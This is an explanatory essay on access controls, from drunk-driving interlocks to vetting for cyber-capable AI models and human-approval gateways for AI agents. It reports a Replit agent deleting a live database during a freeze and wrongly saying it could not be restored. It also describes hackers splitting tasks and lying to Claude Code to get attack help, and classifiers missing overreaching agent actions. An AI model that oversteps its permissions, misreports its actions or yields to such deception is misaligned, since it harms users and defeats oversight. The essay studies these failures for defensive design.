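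Even The Blaze's critical column accepts that the law creates no "kill switch" for police or officials to turn off a car remotely, although Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, has claimed that cars could "be controlled by the government". The more realistic privacy concern is what happens to the readings. Chris Swonger, who heads the Distilled Spirits Council, an alcohol trade group that supports the law, says the technology won't share data. Streetsblog USA's *Experts urge feds to get impaired driving tech right* (2024) adds that monitoring systems generally don't store the images they analyse.

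These assurances describe how the technology might work but don't bind manufacturers, and NHTSA still lists privacy and cybersecurity among the issues it has to settle. The EU's stricter regulation requires driver-monitoring data to be processed within a closed system, kept from third parties and deleted immediately afterwards. An American rule could do the same, and the case for it is stronger with alcohol, since a reading could become evidence in a prosecution or an insurance dispute. But deleting everything would make it harder for drivers to prove that their car had wrongly stopped them. A compromise would be to keep the reading in the car for a few days and let only the driver release it.

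NHTSA puts the cost of each road death at about $14.1 million, which allows a rough comparison of lives saved with drivers stranded. If equipping every car prevented 10,000 deaths a year, the benefit would be $141 billion, or about $620 for each of the 227 million wrongful stops at 99.9% specificity. The mandate could therefore be worthwhile if the average wrongful stop cost less than that, leaving aside the price of the equipment. Many stops would result only in a taxi fare or a missed appointment, but a few could be disastrous, such as one that stranded a family fleeing a wildfire.

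The estimated benefit is optimistic, because some drivers would defeat the technology and old cars would stay on the road for decades. The calculation also leaves out the prevention of non-fatal injuries, which would add to the benefit, and people's reactions to a car that wrongly stopped them every year. A 1974 rule required that cars not start until the front-seat occupants had fastened their seat belts. Public anger led Congress to abolish it within a year. Even a perfect sensor would face the objection that preventing a wrong takes away a moral choice.

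It may be more practical to make the technology voluntary at first. NHTSA is considering listing it in its safety information for new-car buyers, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety plans to include features that address impaired driving in the criteria for its top safety award by 2030. Voluntary use would show how often the technology fails in ordinary driving before everyone had to rely on it. It would probably save fewer lives at first than a requirement, because people who regularly drive drunk have little reason to choose a car that stops them.

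## Trying to judge the user's intentions and character

A sober, alert driver can still intend to run somebody over, and a breath test won't detect this. To stop such a driver, an access control system would have to respond to intentions or character. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, some people believed a machine could detect these directly.

### Keely's motor and Steiner's moral machines

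John Keely, a Philadelphia inventor, claimed in the 1870s to have discovered an "etheric" force that could drive engines. Investors paid for decades of work, but he never produced an engine they could sell. According to the Theosophical Publishing House's *Keely, John Worrel*, nobody but Keely seemed able to make the motor work. In one story, an operator copied Keely's actions without result, then succeeded when Keely put a hand on his shoulder.

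Helena Blavatsky, a founder of the spiritual movement theosophy, thought that the motor needed a person with unusual powers and that humanity wasn't ready for it. Unger (1964), in *On “Mechanical Occultism”*, quotes her prediction that the world would get only what "it can be safely entrusted" with, and by this reasoning every failure of the motor counted as evidence for it.

Rudolf Steiner, who founded a related movement called anthroposophy, turned the idea into a moral test. *The Royal Art in a New Form* (Rudolf Steiner e.Lib, 1906), a translation of a lecture he gave in Berlin, predicts a force that only selfless love could set in motion. The force would drive machines that "cease to function if egoistical people make use of them". Steiner gave Keely's motor as an example and insisted that Keely had not deceived anyone.

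In a 1916 lecture, translated in the Rudolf Steiner Archive's *Insertion of Early Human Destiny into Extraterrestial Relationships*, Steiner described a motor that a person would start by making certain hand movements, which would send pulses through the air. If "evilly disposed" people made the same movements, they would produce different pulses and the machine would not work.

By then the evidence against Keely had been public for years. After he died in 1898, investigators took his workshop apart and found that his machines ran on compressed air from hidden ducts, according to Humanities' *The "Etheric Force Machine"* (2010). Nikola Tesla agreed about the compressed air but said it didn't prove that Keely meant to deceive, according to Tesla Universe's *Knew Keeley's Secret*. Tesla's view seems generous, because Keely had told visitors that one of his air tubes was a solid wire and refused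 to let anyone cut it.

If an inventor were working a hidden valve, we would expect the motor to run only when the inventor was in the room. A fair test would have moved the machine to another building and let strangers examine it. Nobody has demonstrated a machine that responds to its user's moral character, but some of Steiner's followers are still trying to build one. Das Goetheanum's *The Strader Gadget* announces a seminar by a non-profit company developing "moral technology", but gives no test results.

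Even if somebody had built the motor, a sensor for Steiner's hand signs could only have tested the user's hand movements, not their intentions or character. It might have rejected a kind person with a tremor and accepted a cruel person who had practised.

### Why intention is harder to test than sobriety

A manufacturer can calibrate a breath sensor with air containing a known amount of alcohol, but there is no such reference for intention. Even counting a test's errors is hard, because when someone it labels malicious does nothing wrong, the test may have been mistaken, or the person may have changed their mind or feared being caught.

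Intentions can also change after the check. An honest employee may run up gambling debts or learn that the company is about to dismiss them. Repeating the check helps less than repeating an alcohol test, because someone who has turned against their employer can give the same answers as before.

People can also fake good intentions. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to the Soviet Union, passed two lie-detector tests while spying. In 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. They told the model that they worked for a legitimate security company and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

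Finally, the same act can serve good and bad ends. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer might ask this to repair the code, and a thief might ask it about stolen code. Even a model that interpreted the request correctly could fail to distinguish the two users, because they differ in what they do with the answer.

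### What designers check instead

Designers therefore check things that are easier to observe and infer the user's intentions from them.

| What the designer checks | What a good result suggests | How a malicious person could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Background, health and references (vetting) | The person is reliable and under little pressure | Have a clean history |
| Stated purpose | The person has a legitimate reason | Lie |
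| Past conduct | The person will go on behaving well | Behave well until the access is worth abusing |
| Accountability, such as a verified name and a log | The person expects punishment for misuse | Use someone else's name, or live beyond the law's reach |
| The request itself | The task is a normal part of honest work | Split the task into harmless-looking parts |

Unlike the other four, accountability can deter people without anyone judging their intentions correctly. Someone who would like to misuse a machine may decide against it if the log will show their name. But this has little effect on a foreign government's hackers, and it could not have deterred the Germanwings co-pilot, who intended to die.

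The checks are more useful in combination. A stated purpose is weak evidence when someone first applies, because lying is easy, but a reviewer can compare it with the user's later conduct. If a user who applied for access to test their own company's website starts asking how to get into a hospital's network, the reviewer has a reason to investigate.

### How the US military screens people who work with nuclear weapons

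The US military's Personnel Reliability Program is probably the most demanding vetting of this kind. It covers people whose jobs give them access to nuclear weapons or the systems that control them, including Minuteman launch officers. The vetting continues after the first check, just as a breath-alcohol interlock retests the driver.

Before someone starts the job, investigators look into their background and medical staff review their physical and mental health. A designated official, often the unit's commander, then examines their record, interviews them and decides whether to certify them. The programme requires a deeper background investigation for "critical" positions, whose holders have both access and technical knowledge, than for "controlled" positions, such as those held by guards.

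After certification, supervisors and colleagues must report worrying changes in a person, such as heavy drinking, money trouble or erratic behaviour. Certified people must also report facts about themselves, including new medical treatment. The official can immediately suspend someone from nuclear duties while checking whether the problem is serious. The official can do this on weak evidence because a wrongful suspension may mean only a few days of missed work, but permanent removal can end a career and should require much stronger evidence.

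In the 1970s and 1980s the military typically removed thousands of people a year from the programme, a few per cent of those certified. Common reasons included drug use, drinking and negligence. All of them had passed the initial screening, which is a good reason to keep checking people after certification. But the removals don't show how many people would have misused a weapon. That number was probably tiny, so nearly everyone removed would never have misused one, by the same base-rate arithmetic as with sober drivers.

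Nobody has ever set off an American nuclear weapon without authority. The screening may be part of the reason, but so may the code locks and the two-person rule, and perhaps none of the people involved ever wanted to set one off.

The programme depends heavily on people reporting each other, and they often don't. In 2014 the Air Force found that dozens of launch officers at a base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating. Many officers could have reported it, but investigators discovered it while looking into a separate drug case. Cheating on a test is much less serious than misusing a missile, but the programme was meant to find this kind of dishonesty.

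Self-reporting has a similar weakness. An officer who admits to depression may lose the job, and so has a reason to hide the illness or avoid treatment. The Germanwings co-pilot hid doctors' notes that declared him unfit to work. If a programme punishes people too severely for being honest, those who run it may learn less about the people they most need to help. Temporary suspension with a realistic chance of return reduces this problem, provided people believe they will return.

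### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

AI developers face a related problem with models that are good at computer security. The models refuse many requests that could help an attacker, which also obstructs the people who defend computer systems. In February 2026 OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that relaxes some refusals for approved users.

In April OpenAI added more tiers and a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to the programme. The company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. The programme has since become part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of cybersecurity products.

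At the end of November 2026, Daybreak had two tiers of trusted access. Blue was for ordinary defensive work, such as analysing malicious software or checking that a repair worked. Red was for advanced work, including authorised attempts to break into an organisation's own systems. Adults with an eligible paid plan could apply as individuals for Blue but not Red. Companies and governments could also apply for Daybreak.

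OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". It may ask an organisation to describe its security skills and the work it wants to do. For a large company, OpenAI may check the organisation instead of each employee. The company then chooses which employees get access, so the employer mostly judges each person's character.

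Individuals also need a hardware security key, a small device that they register with their account. The key must meet FIDO2, a sign-in standard that lets a device prove it holds a secret without revealing it. The secret has to stay on the key, so a passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. When the user registers the key, it must send signed information that lets OpenAI verify the key's model.

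Existing individual users had until 1 October 2026 to meet this requirement. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, users who stop meeting it can lose their approval. They must then verify their identity again, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee that it will readmit them.

The key makes it much harder for a thief to use an approved account, because a stolen password is no longer enough. Criminals value these accounts because they get fewer refusals. But the key provides no evidence of what its owner intends, and an approved user could still sign in and hand the computer to someone else.

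What approval changes depends on the model.

| Model | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models | Standard refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard refusals | Standard refusals, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard refusals | Standard refusals | Fewer refusals |
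| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

An individual with Blue approval therefore gets no extra help from the newest general models. OpenAI requires more evidence about the user as its models become more capable, which is sensible if a mistake with a stronger model could do more damage.

Approval takes effect only after an administrator, if there is one, enables Daybreak and the user turns it on for a request. Even in the Red tier, the model still refuses some requests, such as those that look abusive or are too ambiguous. Users can't pass their access on to customers, and they may work only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. The model usually can't confirm that permission. If a user asks it to test a hospital's website, for example, it may not be able to tell whether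 the hospital hired them.

Daybreak has much less information about people's lives than the nuclear programme does. No supervisor tells OpenAI that a user has started drinking or run into debt. However, OpenAI can automatically monitor for suspicious requests, whereas a commander sees only part of what a launch officer does. Monitoring requests probably detects misuse better once it begins, while colleagues are more likely to notice beforehand that someone is in trouble.

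### Anthropic's smaller group

Anthropic was more restrictive in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release widely. Axios reported that only about 40 organisations were getting access. Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

A developer can examine 40 organisations individually and stay in close contact with them. If they include the makers of widely used software, their repairs also protect many people who never use the model. But a group this small leaves out most security companies and many of the volunteers who maintain free software. OpenAI's approach can reach far more defenders, but OpenAI can't get to know each of its thousands of applicants.

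Matin's criticism also applies to OpenAI to some extent. A programme that considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity is choosing among honest applicants, and Daybreak reserves its most permissive models for approved organisations. By the end of the year, both approaches involved a company deciding whom to trust, and they differed mainly in how many users they could admit.

### How much depends on the vetting

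The best argument for tiered access is that a single setting for everyone will be too strict for defenders or too loose for attackers. Suppose a strict filter refuses 30% of defenders' requests and allows 5% of attackers' requests, while a relaxed filter refuses 2% and allows 50%. If vetting admits 80% of defenders and 10% of attackers to the relaxed filter, the share of defenders' requests refused falls from 30% to 7.6%, but the share of attackers' requests allowed rises from 5% to 9.5%.

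If the vetting admitted only 1% of attackers, that share would rise to just under 5.5%, and the programme would look worthwhile. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the vetting's false acceptance rate. The attackers who get through may also be the most skilled and best organised, in which case the average would understate the harm.

OpenAI gives no rate for false acceptances or false rejections in its launch announcement or its guidance for Daybreak applicants. In the mid-November version of its troubleshooting guide, OpenAI admits to a technical fault in the verification process. It removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It did not disclose how many accounts were affected, what the fault was or whether anyone had misused the access.

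OpenAI could measure part of the false acceptance rate by having testers apply under false identities and for invented companies. If it rejected 300 such applications and accepted none, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of similar ones would succeed. To check for false rejections, a second team could review a random sample of refused applications without seeing why they were refused.

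The first test would show how well OpenAI detects false identities, but it wouldn't cover real security professionals with bad intentions. In December 2025, two American security professionals pleaded guilty over a series of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. One had managed a security company's response to attacks, and the other had negotiated with ransomware gangs for victims. A check on identity and purpose might well have approved them, because their jobs gave them a plausible reason to study ransomware. Monitoring their requests would have had a better chance of catching them if the requests had named companies that hadn't hired them.

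### Exclusion, privacy and the power to choose

The rules also shut out some legitimate users. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and nobody under 18 can have individual access. People whose employers manage their accounts can't turn on the security setting that individual access requires, so they depend on their employers to apply. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, so an applicant who is wrongly refused may have no way to find out why.

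People who are refused access can try other developers' models, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Attackers can do the same. In February, OpenAI expected that many models with strong cyber abilities would soon be widely available. These alternatives make refusal less damaging, but they also reduce what any one developer's access controls can achieve.

Privacy is a more serious problem for some researchers than for others. Identity checks let OpenAI connect a person's security work with their real name, and approval doesn't include "zero data retention", a separate arrangement that limits what OpenAI stores. Stored requests can help catch misuse, but they may also describe flaws that a company hasn't yet repaired. Someone who investigates government spyware under a pseudonym may reasonably decide not to apply. An independent organisation could instead verify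 the researcher and give OpenAI only a code, revealing the name if there were good evidence of abuse. This would preserve most of the deterrent effect, although the organisation would need strong security of its own.

The developer's power to choose who gets access may matter more as these models improve. OpenAI sells security products and also decides which other security companies get its most permissive models. It could therefore favour its customers or hold back a competitor, though there is no public evidence that it has done so. Its guidance says that buying its services doesn't guarantee approval.

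Giving written reasons for refusals and allowing appeals to an outside body would make unfair decisions easier to detect. The main objection is that an attacker could learn from detailed reasons how to pass next time. The appeals body could avoid this by examining the full reasons and giving the applicant only a short explanation.

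## Putting human approval in front of an AI system's actions

An AI agent can do something its user never wanted, even if that user was carefully vetted. Designers therefore add checks on the agent's actions, usually by holding the riskier ones until a person approves them.

Suppose an agent helps run a water plant. At 14:00 it forecasts high demand and proposes raising the outlet pressure of pump 4 from 4.0 to 4.5 bar until 18:00. Too little pressure would leave houses on a hill without water, and too much could burst an old pipe. An approval system might handle the request as follows.

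1. Interception. The agent's command goes to a separate program, the gateway. The agent has no password for the pump and no network route to it.
2. Rule lookup. The gateway compares the command with the plant's rules. Changes of up to 0.1 bar go ahead, settings above 5 bar are forbidden, and anything else needs approval.
3. Hold. The gateway saves the request and leaves the pump alone.
4. Display. The duty operator sees the current setting, the proposed one and the readings behind the proposal.
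5. Authentication. The operator signs in with a security key, and the gateway checks that this person may approve changes to pump 4.
6. Expiry. If nobody has answered by 14:10, the request lapses.
7. Execution. The gateway confirms that the command is the one the operator approved, then sends it once.
8. Record. The gateway stores the proposal, the decision and the result.

In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, Song (2026) builds a method for business agents on the same division of work, in which the model proposes actions and a control system outside it authorises and executes them. Song illustrates the method with examples but doesn't test it in a controlled experiment. Song suggests automatically testing the hold for approval before each release, to confirm that the system stops before acting and obeys both a simulated approval and a simulated refusal.

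### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a gate

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze, during which nothing in the live system was supposed to change. According to SFist (2025), the agent also had instructions to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". It deleted the live database anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion.

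The instruction could only influence what the model attempted. Apparently nothing outside the model checked the agent's command against that instruction, and the agent already had working access to the live database.

Instructions are still useful because they reduce the number of bad proposals. But suppose a model is told to ask for approval before each irreversible call and does so 99.9% of the time. If a company's agents together make 20 such calls an hour, one will go ahead without a request about every 50 hours.

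When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had "panicked". That reply is weak evidence about the cause, because a model generates explanations of its conduct the same way it generates any other text. The agent also told him the system couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

Replit responded mainly by changing what the agent could reach. It began automatically separating development databases from live ones "to prevent this categorically", Masad said in a statement quoted by Tom's Hardware. The company also improved its tools for restoring data and started work on a mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. Separating the databases removes the hazard from ordinary development work, but the agent will sometimes have a legitimate reason to change live data, and those changes need human approval.

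### Writing the rule and describing the request

A rule that allows small changes without approval also needs a limit on their total. Under the plant's rule, ten automatic increases of 0.1 bar would raise the pressure by 1 bar without anyone approving it.

EU payment law deals with a similar problem. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) allows a bank to skip the full identity check on a remote payment of up to €30, but only while such payments since the last full check total no more than €100 or number no more than five. The plant could similarly measure each change from the last setting that a person approved.

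The gateway should write the description of the request from the command it will send. If the agent writes the description, it can differ from the command. For example, an agent that has confused two pumps might describe a change to pump 4 while its command names pump 14. The agent's reasons may still help the operator, but the screen should label them as the agent's.

The operator also needs to know which information is missing. Song distinguishes a search that finds nothing from a search that fails. If the gateway queries the leak-detection system for alarms and gets no response, the screen should show "alarm status unknown", not "no alarms". Song also warns that an interface can display a result of "insufficient evidence" as a green card marked "Confirmed". That card misleads the operator even if every program behind the screen worked correctly.

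### Binding the approval to exact content

The approval has to cover the exact content of the command. If the gateway stored only "request approved", a fault or an intruder could change the command afterwards and the approval would still look valid.

For electronic payments, EU law calls this "dynamic linking". When a customer pays a plumber €80 online, the bank must make the customer aware of the amount and payee, and the system must generate an authentication code specific to both. The bank accepts the code only once, and any change to the amount or payee invalidates it. The bank must also protect the information on the customer's screen, because a customer who sees a false amount may authorise the wrong payment.

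The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology. Its preamble (European Commission, 2018) mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible solutions. The European Banking Authority adds that the customer's device doesn't have to compute the code.

The water plant could use a digital signature. The gateway writes the command in a fixed format and computes a digest, a short code that changes if any character of the command changes. The operator's device signs the digest with a secret that never leaves the device. Just before sending the command, the gateway recomputes the command's digest and checks it against the signature. If somebody has changed 4.5 bar to 4.8, the check fails and the command doesn't run.

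The signature protects only the details that the signed command includes.

| Detail | Pump example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Pump 4 | Using the approval for another pump |
| Value | 4.5 bar | A larger rise |
| Duration | Until 18:00 | High pressure all night |
| Starting conditions | Pump 4 near 4.0 bar, pump 5 off | Acting after the situation has changed |
| Deadline | 14:15 | Using an old approval |
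| Request number | A number used once | Running the command twice |

A command is safer if it gives an absolute value. If it said "raise by 0.5 bar" and a network fault made the gateway send it twice, the pump would go to 5.0 bar instead of 4.5. Sending "set to 4.5 bar" twice does no harm.

The starting conditions are easy to overlook. Suppose an operator reads a request, a colleague then switches on pump 5, and the operator approves the request a minute later. The command has not changed, but with two pumps running it may now be dangerous. The gateway should reject it and ask for approval again. Too many conditions would make approvals fail over trivial changes, so designers should include only those that could alter the decision, and allow some tolerance.

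When one approval covers a batch of payments, the regulation requires the code to be specific to the total amount and the payees. Read literally, this doesn't fix how much each payee gets. A total of pump settings would be useless, so an approval covering several pumps should list every setting.

An approval, like a launch order, can be authentic and still unwise. If a fraudster persuades a customer to send €5,000, the customer's approval code is still valid.

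### Approving on a separate device

Some agents can operate a computer's screen and mouse. If the operator approves requests on a computer that the agent also controls, the agent might be able to press the approval button. A faulty program on that computer could also show the operator the wrong command. Moving the approval to another device greatly reduces both risks.

One standard for this is Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, or CIBA. An application starts the process by asking an identity service to contact a particular person, whereas in an ordinary web login the user starts it in a browser. The service sends a request to the person's phone, where they sign in and accept or refuse. If they accept, the application receives a token, a digital pass it can present to other systems. The application can also display a short code on both its own screen and the phone, so the person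 can tell which request they are answering.

IBM describes a system for AI agents that it developed with the identity company Auth0 and the security-key maker Yubico. The system uses CIBA, and policies determine which actions need approval. For those actions, the responsible person receives a message such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X", and for the riskiest ones they must also tap a hardware key. IBM presents the result as clear proof that a specific, verified person authorised the action.

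That claim is a little too strong, and it comes from companies that sell the parts. Unless the key also requires a PIN or fingerprint, a colleague who found it on a desk could tap it. These keys also usually have no screen, so the person approving a command relies on a phone or computer to show the right one.

The token also needs to include the details of what the person approved. Otherwise it shows only that they approved something, and the gateway can't check the command against their decision.

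Under EU payment law, a customer may use one phone for the whole process, without a second device, if the bank reduces the risk of the phone being compromised, for example by running the security functions in a separate protected part of it. A plant can be stricter because it has far fewer approvers than a bank has customers. Phones may have no signal in a pump room, so a fixed approval terminal might be more practical.

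### Expiry and the record

An approval system needs one time limit for answering a request and another for using the approval. The right lengths depend on how quickly the situation changes. In Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for software developers, a sample expense claim can wait seven days. In another example, the system sends a reminder after four hours and passes the request to a manager after 24. Seven days would be too long for a pump, because the forecast behind the request is out of date within hours.

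When a request lapses, the ordinary controller keeps pump 4 at 4.0 bar. This works only if leaving the pump alone is reasonably safe. If pressure is already falling, the gateway should call a second operator well before the deadline.

The record should identify the agent, the person it was working for and the person who approved the action. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), security guidance from the US and allied governments, recommends logging AI systems under identities distinct from those of users and ordinary machines.

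In *Pegasus AI Studio*, Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026) run agents on shared scientific computers under the user's own identity. This keeps an agent within the user's privileges and lets the facility know whom to contact if something goes wrong. However, the job scheduler receives the same identity whether the user or the agent submitted the job. Recording the agent's identity as well would remove this ambiguity and keep the advantages.

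The approver's name also has to come from the verified sign-in. Cloudflare's sample code instead takes the name from text submitted with the approval. That is fine for a demonstration, but in a real plant anyone able to submit an approval could enter a colleague's name.

Song's design also records actions that the rules allowed automatically or refused. If the log shows the agent repeatedly proposing 5.2 bar, the limit may be too strict or the forecast may be wrong, and plant staff should find out which.

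### Letting a classifier replace most prompts

A water plant might produce a few approval requests a day, whereas a coding agent can produce hundreds. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the approval prompts in Claude Code and that many stopped paying close attention to them. In March 2026 the company described auto mode, in which a classifier makes most of these decisions instead.

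Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. The first covers actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and actions that match a narrow rule the user has set. These run without a check. The second tier covers edits inside the project folder, which also run without a check because the user can review and undo them later. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. Auto mode also suspends very broad permissions, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

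The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong justification can't influence it. It also doesn't receive the results of earlier actions, so if a user asks the agent to "cancel my job" and the agent names a particular job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it. Anthropic accepted this limitation partly because the classifier did worse at catching overreaching actions when it received the extra text.

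The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information more carefully and can release the action. Anthropic tested the first stage alone and then both together.

| Test | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
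| Attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 artificial ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage flagged, so it can reduce false rejections but not false acceptances. For an agent that makes 20 calls an hour, the fall in the false rejection rate from 8.5% to 0.4% means about one wrongful block every 12 hours instead of nearly two an hour.

The 17% figure is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

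In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes. Both the agent and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried to correct the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

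Even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, most blocks may be mistaken. If one action in 1,000 overreaches, then in 10,000 actions the classifier would block about eight of the ten that overreach, along with about 40 harmless ones. This is tolerable in software because the agent usually tries another approach. The same proportion of mistaken blocks would be much harder to accept if each block stranded a driver.

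When one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent receives it as a user's request, so the task looks authorised even if no person asked for it. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, and checks the second agent's actions before the results come back.

Anthropic later had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test the classifier with artificial attacks. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment it was protecting. These attacks were malicious, so the figures aren't comparable with the 17%. Anthropic also added "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets to an outside service. The classifier is designed never to approve these actions, and a user who wants to take one has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

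From 14 August 2026, auto mode was the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. Enterprise customers and API users still had to turn it on, but Anthropic planned to change this within about a month. On 22 October, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same three plans the following week. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached their organisations.

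Anthropic continues to recommend that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. A pump that supplies a town would surely count.

### Advice on AI in industrial control

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published voluntary guidance in December 2025 with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise operators of critical infrastructure to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop.

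The agencies are stricter about large language models, the kind of AI behind Claude Code, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". These models can produce plausible but false information. The agencies expect plants to use them mainly on business networks, with simpler predictive models closer to the machinery. A language-model agent that changes pump settings would go beyond these typical uses, even with an approval step.

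The agencies also advise owners to consider whether an established technology would be enough before they choose AI. An ordinary controller can hold a pump at 4.5 bar without a language model. The plant might therefore use AI only to forecast demand and let the operator enter the new setting. The plant would then no longer need most of the approval system, though the operator would have a little more work.

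If the plant does use an agent, CISA prefers data to flow out of the control network without giving the AI system lasting access back in. The agent could then read pressures from a copy of the data, and any change would have to go through the gateway. The agencies warn that attackers can manipulate AI systems to bypass safety measures, so the approval system needs protection too.

Operators should also set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. This requires staff who can still run the plant without the AI. The agencies expect human involvement to keep people in practice, but also warn that heavy reliance on AI erodes their skills. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what staff do, since working out a suitable pressure before looking at the AI's proposal gives them much more practice than only pressing "approve".

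Approval doesn't replace conventional protection. A pressure switch should still stop the pump at 5.5 bar, whatever the agent proposes or the operator approves.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include safety components used in supplying water, so the Act probably covers an agent that decides when to shut down a pump to protect the pipes, but it may not cover one that adjusts the pressure only to save electricity.

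The duty was due to apply to such systems from August 2026. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, such as machinery, that other EU safety laws regulate. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the change took effect on 27 July.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. At the water plant, the stop button might return pump 4 to its ordinary controller, since switching the pump off could leave the town without water.

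Developers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. A warning during training might satisfy this wording, but knowing about the bias doesn't necessarily prevent it.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. Oversight measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context, so a human on the loop may be enough in some cases. The plant could comply without asking anyone to approve a 0.1 bar change.

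The rule is much more specific for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd by comparing it with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. As with nurses' double checks, the second check should be independent of the first.

This requirement doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match can do some of the most harm in these areas, since it may lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. An exception may be reasonable when police have minutes to find a kidnapped child, but it is harder to justify when they have a day to check a photograph.

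## Testing whether human approvers catch dangerous requests

An approval step helps only if the person refuses the requests they should refuse. Even if the water plant had a secure gateway, signed commands and a complete log, an operator could still burst a pipe by approving a change without reading it. The most direct way to measure this risk is to slip in requests that the operator should refuse and count the refusals.

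### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic commissioned a test of this kind before making auto mode the default in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

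The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the time when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after they had answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

The decline is probably due to fatigue or habit, but it may also reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Even if fatigue explains the whole decline, it can't be the main problem, because testers who had barely begun approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

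There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% directly to working developers. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result in support of a new default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose if a command deleted everything, and some may have assumed that the experimenters wouldn't let them do real damage. Developers protecting their own code would probably do better, though the study can't show how much. But the testers also knew about the evaluation, which may have made them more careful than usual.

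Each tester saw only one planted command, so we also can't tell from the average whether one tester in seven reads every prompt carefully or every tester reads carefully one time in seven. Choosing better reviewers could help in the first case but not in the second.

The article doesn't say how often the testers or the classifier wrongly refused harmless commands in this experiment. This matters because a reviewer who refused everything would score 100%. The classifier's 89% was also measured on clearly dangerous commands. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation of auto mode, used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, particularly because auto mode let file edits through unchecked.

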